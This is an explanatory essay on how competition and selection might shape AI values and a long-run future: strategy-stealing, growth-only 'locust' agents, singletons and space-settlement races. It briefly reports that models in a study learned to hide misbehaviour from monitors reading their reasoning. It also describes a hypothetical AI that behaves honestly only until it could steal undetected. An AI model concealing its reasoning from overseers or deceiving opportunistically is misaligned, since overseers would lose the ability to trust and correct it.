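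AIs seem likely to remember and communicate better than people. An AI could keep a record of every dealing, while a person may forget what somebody did 60 years ago. A system that expects to last indefinitely has no final dealing in which it can safely cheat. Millidge also expects AIs to share their internal states directly, which would convey far more information than speech. But a reputation is useful only if it belongs to the right system and still predicts its behavior. A developer can retrain a trustworthy system overnight, and a system with a bad record might start again under a new name.

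Many human values, such as honesty and loyalty, exist because cheating is possible but others can often catch and punish it. AIs that could read one another's code and thoughts might be unable to cheat. They could then cooperate more than people ever have and have no use for those values. Millidge thinks this might be a good thing. Such complete transparency is far from certain, though. In the study by Bowen Baker and colleagues, models under pressure learned to hide misbehaviour from anyone who read their reasoning.

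Millidge's remaining condition is limited computing power. He regards rules such as "thou shalt not steal" as shortcuts. Stealing usually brings retaliation, so people do better by ruling it out than by analysing every opportunity. A system with enough computing power could drop the rule and steal whenever it would get away with it. If it calculated that it would never get away with stealing, it would behave exactly like an honest system until circumstances changed.

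### Liking a friend and needing one

In the discussion of Millidge's talk, one reader argued that dropping a rule that no longer works takes no great intelligence. Children learn to ask their parents for lifts and give up the habit when it stops being useful, and people abandon one kind of appointment calendar as soon as they find a better one. He argued that AIs that cooperate because it is useful would stop just as easily once it wasn't, whether they had been following a habit or calculating each time. He wants the kind of care that real friends have for each other's own sake to survive, and he sees little value in cooperation that lasts only while it is useful.

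This objection exposes a gap in Millidge's argument, because competition could favour friendly behaviour without favouring real friendship. But the gap may be smaller than the objection suggests. Selection gave people real affection, perhaps because those who felt it were more reliable allies than those who were always calculating. Training might do the same for AI systems. If AIs could read each other's thoughts, they might also prefer partners whose loyalty didn't depend on calculation, which would give real loyalty an advantage. Transparency could then preserve such values, whereas Millidge expects it to make them unnecessary.

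The same reader compared parts of the talk to a mistake that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had found in an argument by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber thought that an AI built to get better at compressing its sensory data would do science and make art. Both would help a little, but the AI would do much better by arranging to receive an encrypted stream of zeros and then the key, which makes the whole stream compressible at once. Friendship and democracy may likewise be better for a competitor than endless fighting, but an AI may have even better strategies. For instance, an AI that can copy itself may have less need of friends.

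Cooperation among AIs might also leave people out. Another reader largely shared Millidge's outlook but saw no reason to expect that machines' coalitions and affections would include humans, or even machines with conscious experience. Corporations usefully keep agreements and protect their reputations, but this reader thought a world containing only corporations would be dead. A third pointed to how people have treated other animals despite cooperating very well with one another. A fourth expected people to die out early, before any of the interesting cooperation, because selfish, fast-copying systems could exploit their tendency to cooperate even when it doesn't benefit them.

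The reader who had defended real friendship added that no natural force, including spare resources and competition, systematically produces goodness. Millidge mostly agreed, but replied that competition can produce it in some circumstances, and did in human evolution. He still thinks many kinds of competition could lead to cooperation, though that cooperation needn't involve humans or lead to values that people would call good.

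This concedes a lot but still leaves a case for trying to influence the outcome. Millidge tentatively suggests making as many AIs as possible share at least some human values, so that a few badly designed ones would face a large coalition. The AIs needn't all have the same values, as long as the ones they share are decent for humans. People might also join AI society more directly through devices that connect brains to computers. The plan for a friendly majority works only if the majority's values last, which is the point in dispute.

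### Races that everyone would rather stop

In a July 2025 talk in San Francisco, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether goodness can compete. He considers it nearly certain that human workers eventually can't, because AI will do almost every job more efficiently. But human values needn't lose as a result. A hired guard protects children on behalf of parents who care about them, and AIs could likewise do work guided by human values.

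Many researchers worry that it is hard to make an AI pursue human values at all. Carlsmith asks whether good values would still be a handicap if people had solved that problem. He thinks discussions of this question, including Alexander's essay, often fail to distinguish two kinds of trouble.

A negative-sum race, such as an arms race, leaves every party worse off than some alternative open to them. The parties therefore share an interest in an agreement that they can verify and enforce. Carlsmith hopes that better technology will make such agreements easier, and he is fairly optimistic about avoiding many of these races. Some caution is needed, because parties that share an interest in an agreement can still be tempted to break it, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

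The other problem arises when some values give the agents that hold them an advantage. An agreement may not help, because those agents may not want one.

### Copying a rival's strategy

The hope that values bring no such advantage is called the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from a proof in game theory that the second player in noughts and crosses can't have a strategy that always wins. If such a strategy existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use it as though playing second. The extra mark never does any harm, so both players would be certain to win, which is impossible.

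The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano applied the idea to AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose an AI with bad values controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99. People could divide into 99 groups, each with 1 per cent of the resources and as good at gaining influence as the AI. Each group should then end up with as much as the AI, so people would keep 99 per cent of the total. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor.

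The symmetry holds only if each group can do whatever the AI can. An AI with a fixed long-term goal can start pursuing it immediately, whereas people may not yet know what they want in the long run. They could ask their own AIs to gather money and influence for them to use later however they choose. But these AIs would also have to keep people informed and in control, which the rival AI wouldn't have to do.

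The assumption can hold even though some goals are clearly less competitive than others. An AI that cared only about solving a nearly impossible puzzle, for example, would have to spend its resources on the puzzle. The important question is whether the values people actually hold put them at a disadvantage.

### Compete now, enjoy it later

A patient AI that cares about music could compete as well as one that cares only about growth. Making music takes time and energy, but the AI could make none for a thousand years, do exactly what its rival does, and use its share of resources for music afterwards. If all agents were this patient, competition would no longer affect which values survived, and the values that AIs started with would determine how they eventually used their resources.

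The argument holds only if spending eventually becomes safe. If an agent that stops to enjoy its wealth can always be robbed by one that doesn't, it has to keep putting off spending. Either resources must become easy enough to defend, or the competition must end.

A patient agent must also make sure that its successors still want what it wants. Over a thousand years an AI would probably redesign itself many times, and each new version might have slightly different goals. Checking for this uses resources, but an agent that is happy for its successors to gain power, whatever their goals, can skip the checks and adopt new designs sooner.

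Each hypothetical lineage below replaces itself 50 times. The last column gives the resources still under the founder's values, as a percentage of the total a lineage would have if it did no checking.

| Resources spent on checking, per generation | Share of successors that stay loyal, per generation | Resources under the founder's values after 50 generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.5% |
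| 2% | 97% | 7.9% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 0.5% |

A lineage of AIs best preserves its founder's values by checking its members' loyalty a moderate amount. Too much checking is as bad as none, because the lineage stays loyal but grows too slowly. Even in the best case, the founder's values control less than a twelfth of what a lineage indifferent to loyalty would have. Values would also keep changing, which would give selection new variants to act on, so competition would continue to shape them.

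The numbers depend on how many resources it takes to keep successors loyal. If using 0.01 per cent of resources on checks kept 99.99 per cent of successors loyal, AIs with the founder's values would still control 99 per cent as much after 50 generations. Some writers expect loyalty to be about this easy to maintain because software, unlike a child, can be an exact copy of its parent. But exact copies don't improve, and it is harder to ensure the loyalty of a successor with a new design that its maker can't fully understand.

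A lineage of AIs that don't care about loyalty also spreads no particular values, except any that help it spread. The starting point could still have some influence, since animals retain many features their ancestors had hundreds of millions of years ago, despite constant competition. People might therefore pass on a good deal to AI successors, but without being able to guarantee that any single value would last.

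### Agents that want only to grow

Carlsmith's clearest example of a failure of the strategy-stealing assumption is an agent with locust-like values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Unlike an AI that wants paper clips, which has a reason to save steel, this agent saves nothing and would burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner.

Patient agents can't copy the locusts' strategy of wasting resources to grow faster, because it would destroy what they are competing for. Suppose that locusts start with 1 per cent of all resources, as the AI does in Christiano's example, and grow by 1 per cent more than everyone else at each step. After 500 steps they have 59 per cent. This assumes that there is always more to take and that wasting resources speeds up growth. Carlsmith says nobody knows whether it does.

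An agreement wouldn't help either, because the locust wants the burning itself. A human and a paper-clip maker, by contrast, could both gain by agreeing to burn less. Carlsmith says making concessions to an agent like the locust is like cooperating with a leopard. A locust may also enjoy building weapons, so its neighbours would have to arm as well unless they could defend themselves with few resources.

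More ordinary differences could have similar effects. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal when their rivals don't. The most competitive way to run an economy or an army may involve suffering or tyranny, which good agents want to avoid for its own sake. They may also have fragile humans to protect. Some values may be easier than others to spread by persuasion, and agents that don't stop to think may act sooner, even if they would regret it on reflection. Free societies have done well in the past century, but Carlsmith considers a hundred years a very small sample of the possible ways to organise a society.

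He admits that his method is slightly unfair, because he can pick whichever rival would beat good values. Bad agents may have scruples or weaknesses too, and the actual competitors may never include a true locust. Competitive strength also isn't a single ranking, since A may beat B and B beat C while C beats A. But he thinks competition puts steady pressure on agents to become more like the locust. An agent that begins to want power for its own sake may do a little better than one that doesn't, and selection can then favour the next small step.

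### How bleak would it be?

Carlsmith came to regret the word "locust" because using it prejudges the matter, and he doesn't think such a world would necessarily be mindless. Its inhabitants would have to invent things and outwit intelligent rivals. They would be conscious if any system that models itself and its surroundings well enough is conscious. They might get some pleasure from achieving their aims, although he finds this less likely. Their world could also be varied and constantly changing, unlike a uniform universe of paper clips.

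Carlsmith is less hopeful about other goods. Missiles fit their purpose without being very beautiful, which counts against the view that beauty comes from fitness for a purpose, though a gazelle is some evidence for it. Cooperation may be useful among equals without giving anyone a reason to be kind to the weak. There would still be war. He suggests that the result might be something like nature today, and people disagree widely about how good that is. He thinks the chance that unlimited competition would be terrible is high enough that nobody should simply let it happen.

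After the talk, an audience member objected that competition often rewards goodness, since firms in a market compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets serve those who can pay. An AI that wanted staples and another that wanted paper clips could trade and build new factories in a world with no conscious beings. The trades would satisfy both AIs, but that would make the outcome good only if satisfying such preferences is good in itself.

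### The danger of stopping it

If some values win because they are worse, the obvious remedy is to prevent or limit the competition. People could ban creating agents with locust-like values, or limit how fast anyone may reproduce, develop new technology or build weapons. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need a good deal of this, and he finds it frightening. He compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him.

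The controls people get may be very different from the ones they wanted. An authority strong enough to stop dangerous competitors could become a tyranny, or could act like a guild that keeps out newcomers for its own benefit. Even a well-meaning one might end experiment and discovery. It might also fail, because selection goes on at many levels, including inside whatever organisation enforces the rules. Suppressing all selection could also suppress learning and growth.

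Another questioner said that Carlsmith's conclusion sounded much like what liberal democracies already do when they put specific limits on capitalism. Carlsmith largely agreed and said that the truth is sometimes boring. The comparison leaves out that democracies can usually restrain firms because the state is stronger than any firm. Similar limits on AI would need an authority stronger than any of the AIs it restrained.

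## Space settlement, world government and the end of competition

An authority strong enough to restrain every AI would have no rivals. Bostrom calls a world order with such a single decision-making power at the top a singleton. A world government would be a singleton, and so would an AI that nobody could overrule. If cooperation keeps emerging at larger scales, as Teilhard and Stewart expected, the process ends in a singleton.

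Bostrom argues that people could control their own evolution only through a singleton. If one country stops its AI systems from giving up everything except work, systems from less scrupulous countries may displace them, so the limits have to apply everywhere. The economist Robin Hanson (2003) similarly wrote in an online discussion that nobody can take over evolution in the long run without unified control of the universe. But he also worries about what unified control would do.

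### With no rivals left

Selection among groups needs several groups. A single group makes up the whole population in every generation, so the between-group term in Price's equation is zero. The change in the share of cooperators is then just the change inside the group:

Δ*z̄* = (1 − 1)*z* + (*z*′ − *z*) = *z*′ − *z*.

In the earlier two-group example, cooperators gained overall only because group A outgrew group B. If group A had been alone, cooperation would have declined from the start.

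A singleton could prevent this by punishing defectors, but the punishment has to keep working. When a body or a state fails to control its cheats, others can take its place, but a singleton has no rivals, so only its own parts can replace its enforcers if they become corrupt.

Selection would continue among the parts of a singleton, since some officials, firms, customs and AI systems would still spread faster than others. The singleton could hold contests among its provinces and copy the best, as experimenters did with wells of bacteria. But its rulers would choose the criteria for winning, and no outside competitor would expose a bad choice.

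Organisms age, and firms, legal systems and software also tend to decay. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi reports Hanson's worry that a world government without competitors would decay in the same way. This is plausible but untested, because there has never been a world government.

Hanson thinks culture already has a similar problem, which he calls cultural drift. The world once had many peasant communities with their own customs, and famine, disease and conquest removed some of them. Today elites in most countries share many values, few societies collapse, and norms change quickly, so customs can drift a long way before anything corrects them. His main example is birth rates too low to replace the population, and he expects insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, to become much more common.

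Low birth rates are only a few generations old in most countries, and people may deliberately change the customs behind them. If the Amish do become dominant, that would also show that selection among subcultures still works. Hanson judges a culture by whether it lasts, not by whether its members live well.

*The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity* suggests that people could replace selection in the world with selection among ideas and plans, discarding the bad ones before anyone suffers from them. Engineers do this when they reject a bridge design before building it. This works if people can predict the results. But rivals also reveal mistakes that nobody thought to look for, and a singleton, having no rivals, would be especially likely to keep those mistakes.

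### Why no empire took over the world

Conquest can make further conquest easier, because new land pays for more troops, who can take more land. Millidge asks why ancient Egypt didn't end up ruling everyone, and answers that rulers have trouble supervising their agents. A pharaoh has to appoint generals, who may want to be pharaoh, and tax collectors, who may keep the taxes. Economists call this the principal–agent problem.

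Suppose each layer of officials keeps a tenth of the taxes it handles. The ruler then receives 73 per cent of the taxes if there are three layers and 53 per cent if there are six. If holding a distant province costs 60 per cent of its taxes, the province is worth having with three layers but not with six.

Millidge thinks AI could remove much of this limit. An AI could send a copy of itself as its general and stay in constant contact with it. Different AIs could also merge, combining their goals instead of trading with one another. He compares this to the origin of multicellular bodies and thinks minds could grow as dramatically as organisms did.

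Biological history suggests that cooperation is more likely to arise from copying minds than from merging them. Copies resemble the cells of a body, which descend from one egg, and bodies evolved many times. Merging unrelated minds is more like the origin of complex cells, which apparently happened once. Even copies begin to differ as soon as they learn different things. Assadi also doubts that AIs will necessarily coordinate almost perfectly, because systems like today's may understand their own workings no better than people understand their brains.

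Millidge expects a merged mind to have broadly appealing values, since few minds would join one that cared only about paper clips. The need to attract members protects other minds only while they can refuse to join, and a merged mind stronger than everyone outside it could stop offering good terms. Millidge accepts that such a mind might grow into a singleton, though he also imagines minds that join for a while and then separate, as slime mould cells do.

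He calls the main internal danger "mind cancer", in which some parts start copying themselves at the expense of the whole. AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the intended goals, would play the role of the body's defences against cancer. But bodies evolved those defences over many generations in which badly defended bodies died, and each new body starts from one cell. A single merged mind that never reproduces has neither advantage, though unlike a body it could compare its parts with a stored original and restore any that had changed.

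### The speed of light

No merged mind can send signals faster than light. Light takes about 0.04 seconds to cross the Earth's diameter. In that time, a processor running at a billion steps a second completes more than 40 million steps. Light takes nearly 17 minutes to cross a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit. A mind that size could still think quickly within each region, but it would need many minutes to consider anything as a whole.

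Sending a message to the nearest star system and getting a reply would take almost nine years, so a colony there would have to govern itself. Millidge therefore thinks that the size of the largest region with shared values depends on how well an AI can make its distant successors loyal. He adds that an AI might not send a colony if it expected the colony's values to drift from its own.

If others are settling space too, an AI that won't send a colony for fear of disloyal descendants will lose the star to the descendants of an AI that doesn't mind disloyalty.

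### Why the fastest settlers hold the frontier

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a race to settle space that nobody controls. Settlers send "seeds" to "oases", such as stars with usable resources. A seed that reaches an empty oasis grows into a colony, which sends out more seeds. Hanson assumes that settlers differ in their values or can change them, that colonies make their own decisions, and that the process lasts long enough for selection to determine who is at the front. He also assumes that the first to reach an oasis gets it, because property rights would be hard to enforce against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

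Let *R* be the resources a colony has available for seeds when it launches them, *C* what each seed uses, and *A* the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. Near the front almost every oasis is empty, so the expected number of new colonies per colony is

*G* = *R*/(*CA*).

Hanson argues that *G* must be exactly 1 at the leading edge. If it were higher, some colonists could launch slightly sooner, with fewer seeds, and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new leading edge. This would continue until nobody could go faster without dying out.

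In a simple example, oases are 10 light-years apart and one seed in eight survives the trip. A new colony has the resources to send one ordinary seed, which flies at half the speed of light, and the number it could send doubles every five years. A faster seed uses twice the resources, flies at 80 per cent of the speed of light and is just as likely to survive.

| Strategy | Years at each oasis | Years in flight | New colonies per colony | Speed of advance, as a share of light speed |
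|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch 8 ordinary seeds | 15 | 20 | 1 | 29% |
| Wait and launch 16 ordinary seeds | 20 | 20 | 2 | 25% |
| Wait and launch 8 faster seeds | 20 | 12.5 | 1 | 31% |

After 1,000 years, the settlers with faster seeds are about 22 light-years ahead of those who launch early and 58 ahead of those who launch 16 seeds. The last group has the most offspring per generation, but others keep reaching the empty oases first. The winners use twice as many resources on each seed to save two and a half years per hop. Competition burns the commons in this way, as resources that could have supported a way of life go into speed.

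Toughness can help seeds even more than speed. If dust and radiation destroy a constant fraction of seeds per light-year, and tougher seeds travel twice as far on average before being destroyed, their chance of arriving is the square root of an ordinary seed's chance. For example, if one in a trillion ordinary seeds would arrive, one in a million tougher seeds would.

In the cases Hanson could solve in his model of the frontier, seeds do best to wait until a colony's growth slows, since leaving earlier sacrifices too much. The model also leaves large unused regions behind the frontier, because the few colonists who fall behind hurry to catch up. Hanson suggests that a wave of settlers could have passed Earth's neighbourhood without leaving anything astronomers would notice. The apparent absence of aliens is therefore compatible with his model but isn't evidence for it, since a universe with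 no aliens nearby would look the same.

### How much selection would there be?

Selection needs many generations to reshape the settlers. If each generation travels ten light-years, crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide takes 10,000 generations. *Space races*, a later analysis, points out that probes designed for much longer journeys would go through few generations, so competition might lead to different strategies.

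Assadi credits the researcher Carl Shulman with an early argument, from 2012, that settlers with good values could travel almost as fast as any others. The only extra load their probes need is instructions for what to build once the race is over, which add very little to the mass of the engines, shielding and factories. If this load slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after ten billion light-years.

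In an infinite universe, even that small delay would eventually decide the race. But because the universe is expanding, only a limited number of galaxies can ever be reached. Burning resources for speed also becomes less useful as unclaimed space runs out. These are good reasons to doubt that pure expanders would take everything, provided that other settlers can copy their instructions accurately and don't stop too soon.

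### Property rights and speed limits

Hanson's result would change if settlers could reserve an oasis before arriving. They could then take their time, and a claim would no longer go to whoever used the most resources to get there. In *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Assadi suggests that a world government could divide up space and tax the owners. He says policing space is a separate problem, which he doesn't know how to solve.

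A speed limit is hard to enforce once a ship has left. If a rogue ship flies at half the speed of light and has a ten-year lead, a police ship at 60 per cent of the speed of light catches it after a 50-year chase, 30 light-years from home. If both fly at the same speed, the police ship never catches up. Inspectors would have to stop forbidden colony seeds before launch. Hanson (2008) therefore thinks settlers' behaviour depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

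Large regions might also keep order inside their own borders while racing one another. In a 1998 online exchange, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested the pressure for speed would then apply only at the borders, leaving the interiors fairly untouched. Hanson doubted the interiors would stay untouched for long but said somebody would have to model it.

### Can settlers keep what they have?

Reaching a star first matters less if someone else can take it later. Suppose pure expanders reach 60 per cent of the available stars before anyone else. If settled systems can defend themselves with few resources, the expanders keep those stars and others can use the remaining 40 per cent as they like. If attackers usually win, the division won't last and everyone has to arm, as in the contest model.

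Attackers wouldn't necessarily be the fastest expanders. A colony that burned its resources to launch more seeds might be an easy target for slower neighbours who had saved theirs. When attack is strong, selection favours whoever can concentrate the most force, and expanding quickly is only one way to do that.

Distance favours defenders, who can use everything in their own system while attackers must bring their weapons with them. But very fast weapons give little warning. A one-tonne missile launched from ten light-years away at 99 per cent of the speed of light would arrive only about five weeks after the light from its launch, carrying far more energy than all the world's nuclear weapons combined. Destroying a settlement this way might be easier than capturing it with an army, but it would not help an attacker who wanted the factories intact.

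Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people tell him that defence would beat attack in space. One commenter on his talk put the chance of this at perhaps 80 per cent and estimated that letting agents with locust-like values compete freely would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. The commenter gave no calculation for either figure. The two are consistent if such agents take everything when attack is stronger and nothing when defence is. But strong defence protects only places that somebody already holds, so these agents would still keep whatever empty space they reached first.

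The discussion also raised a threat that no local defence could stop. Some physicists think that empty space might not be in its lowest energy state. If an agent could trigger vacuum decay, a collapse to a lower energy state, the destruction would spread at nearly the speed of light. Nobody knows whether this could be triggered, but if it could, even a tiny group could endanger everyone, and each region would need to police every other.

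Assadi's historical example of strong defence is the foragers on some remote islands, such as the Andamans, who kept their way of life for thousands of years because farmers couldn't reach them. Better ships ended that protection for many islands, so a defensive advantage also has to hold against future technology. The expansion of the universe may eventually provide such an advantage by carrying groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel between them. Assadi puts this tens of billions of years away.

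### Three ways to avoid an unchosen future

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen beforehand. The spread of farming is his main historical example. An evolutionary future need not be bad, and its inhabitants might like it, especially if competition had also changed their preferences.

He thinks it can be avoided only through a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong defensive advantage. This gives a lower bound on its probability:

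*P*(evolutionary future) ≥ *P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong coordination, given no world government) × *P*(no strong defence, given neither).

If these probabilities are 60, 70 and 50 per cent, the bound is 21 per cent. Assadi lets readers choose their own numbers and argues that only someone very confident about at least one of the three remedies can dismiss the danger.

The formula requires less than that, since the bound falls to 5 per cent if each remedy has a 63 per cent chance of appearing when the ones before it have failed. The actual risk could be much higher, because a remedy may appear and then fail, or the people in charge may not use it. The figures also apply only if people survive and keep control of AI long enough for the question to arise.

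A world government could form by conquest or by agreement, as when the American states gave more power to a federal government. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 to 15 per cent. A similar leap today could raise a country's share from 15 per cent to nearly all of it. Wealth might not be enough for conquest, though. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery make it very dangerous to attack.

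Coordination without a government has worked on a small scale. Assadi cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's study of fishers in Alanya, Turkey. In the 1970s, the fishers divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved over one spot each day. Everyone got a turn at the best spots, and anyone who found another boat in their spot had a strong reason to object. But settlers many light-years apart would learn about a violation only years later.

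Technology could help by making promises easier to keep. Countries might deposit money they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build machines to enforce it. But a partner could sabotage such a machine. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write nuclear inspection software that looked correct but gave false results. The winning program could count an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

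### Competition, treaty or singleton

These possibilities lead to three broad kinds of long-run order.

| | Continued competition | Negotiated order | Singleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| What limits the strongest powers | Rivals and distance | Agreements that the powers enforce on one another | Only their own rules and parts |
| Selection among the largest units | Strong | Weaker wherever the agreement applies | None |
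| Main danger | Loss of values that don't help in competition | Secret cheating and a return to the race | Tyranny or decay with no outside rival |

A singleton is the most direct way to stop a race, and it could also prevent other disasters. Jebari and Adler (2025) argue in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* that a world system of governance would substantially reduce the risk of human extinction. But Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a totalitarian world state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with, and stagnation might even help it survive.

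A singleton on Earth might not be the largest unit either. If it met aliens who had never stopped competing, its restraint could be a disadvantage. Carlsmith accepts this but guesses that life is too rare for any aliens to be within reach.

Any of the three could last much longer than past political systems. Assadi explains that advanced AI could store a set of values exactly, correct copying errors, work indefinitely and return to an earlier version if its goals changed. William MacAskill of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, argued in a 2025 essay that events this century could therefore have lasting effects on the far future. The possible causes he lists include AI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power and space settlement.

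An institution that can preserve its values may still collapse. One with a one in 10,000 chance of collapsing each year has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years and almost no chance of lasting a million. Assadi points out that even a million-year world government would cover only a small part of the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

How long an agreement needs to last depends on whether attack or defence is stronger. If settled systems are easy to defend, powers could agree on how to divide space, enforce the agreement until each had secured its share, and then largely leave one another alone. Nobody would need permanent power over everyone else. If attack stays stronger, the agreement has to last for as long as the parties can reach one another.
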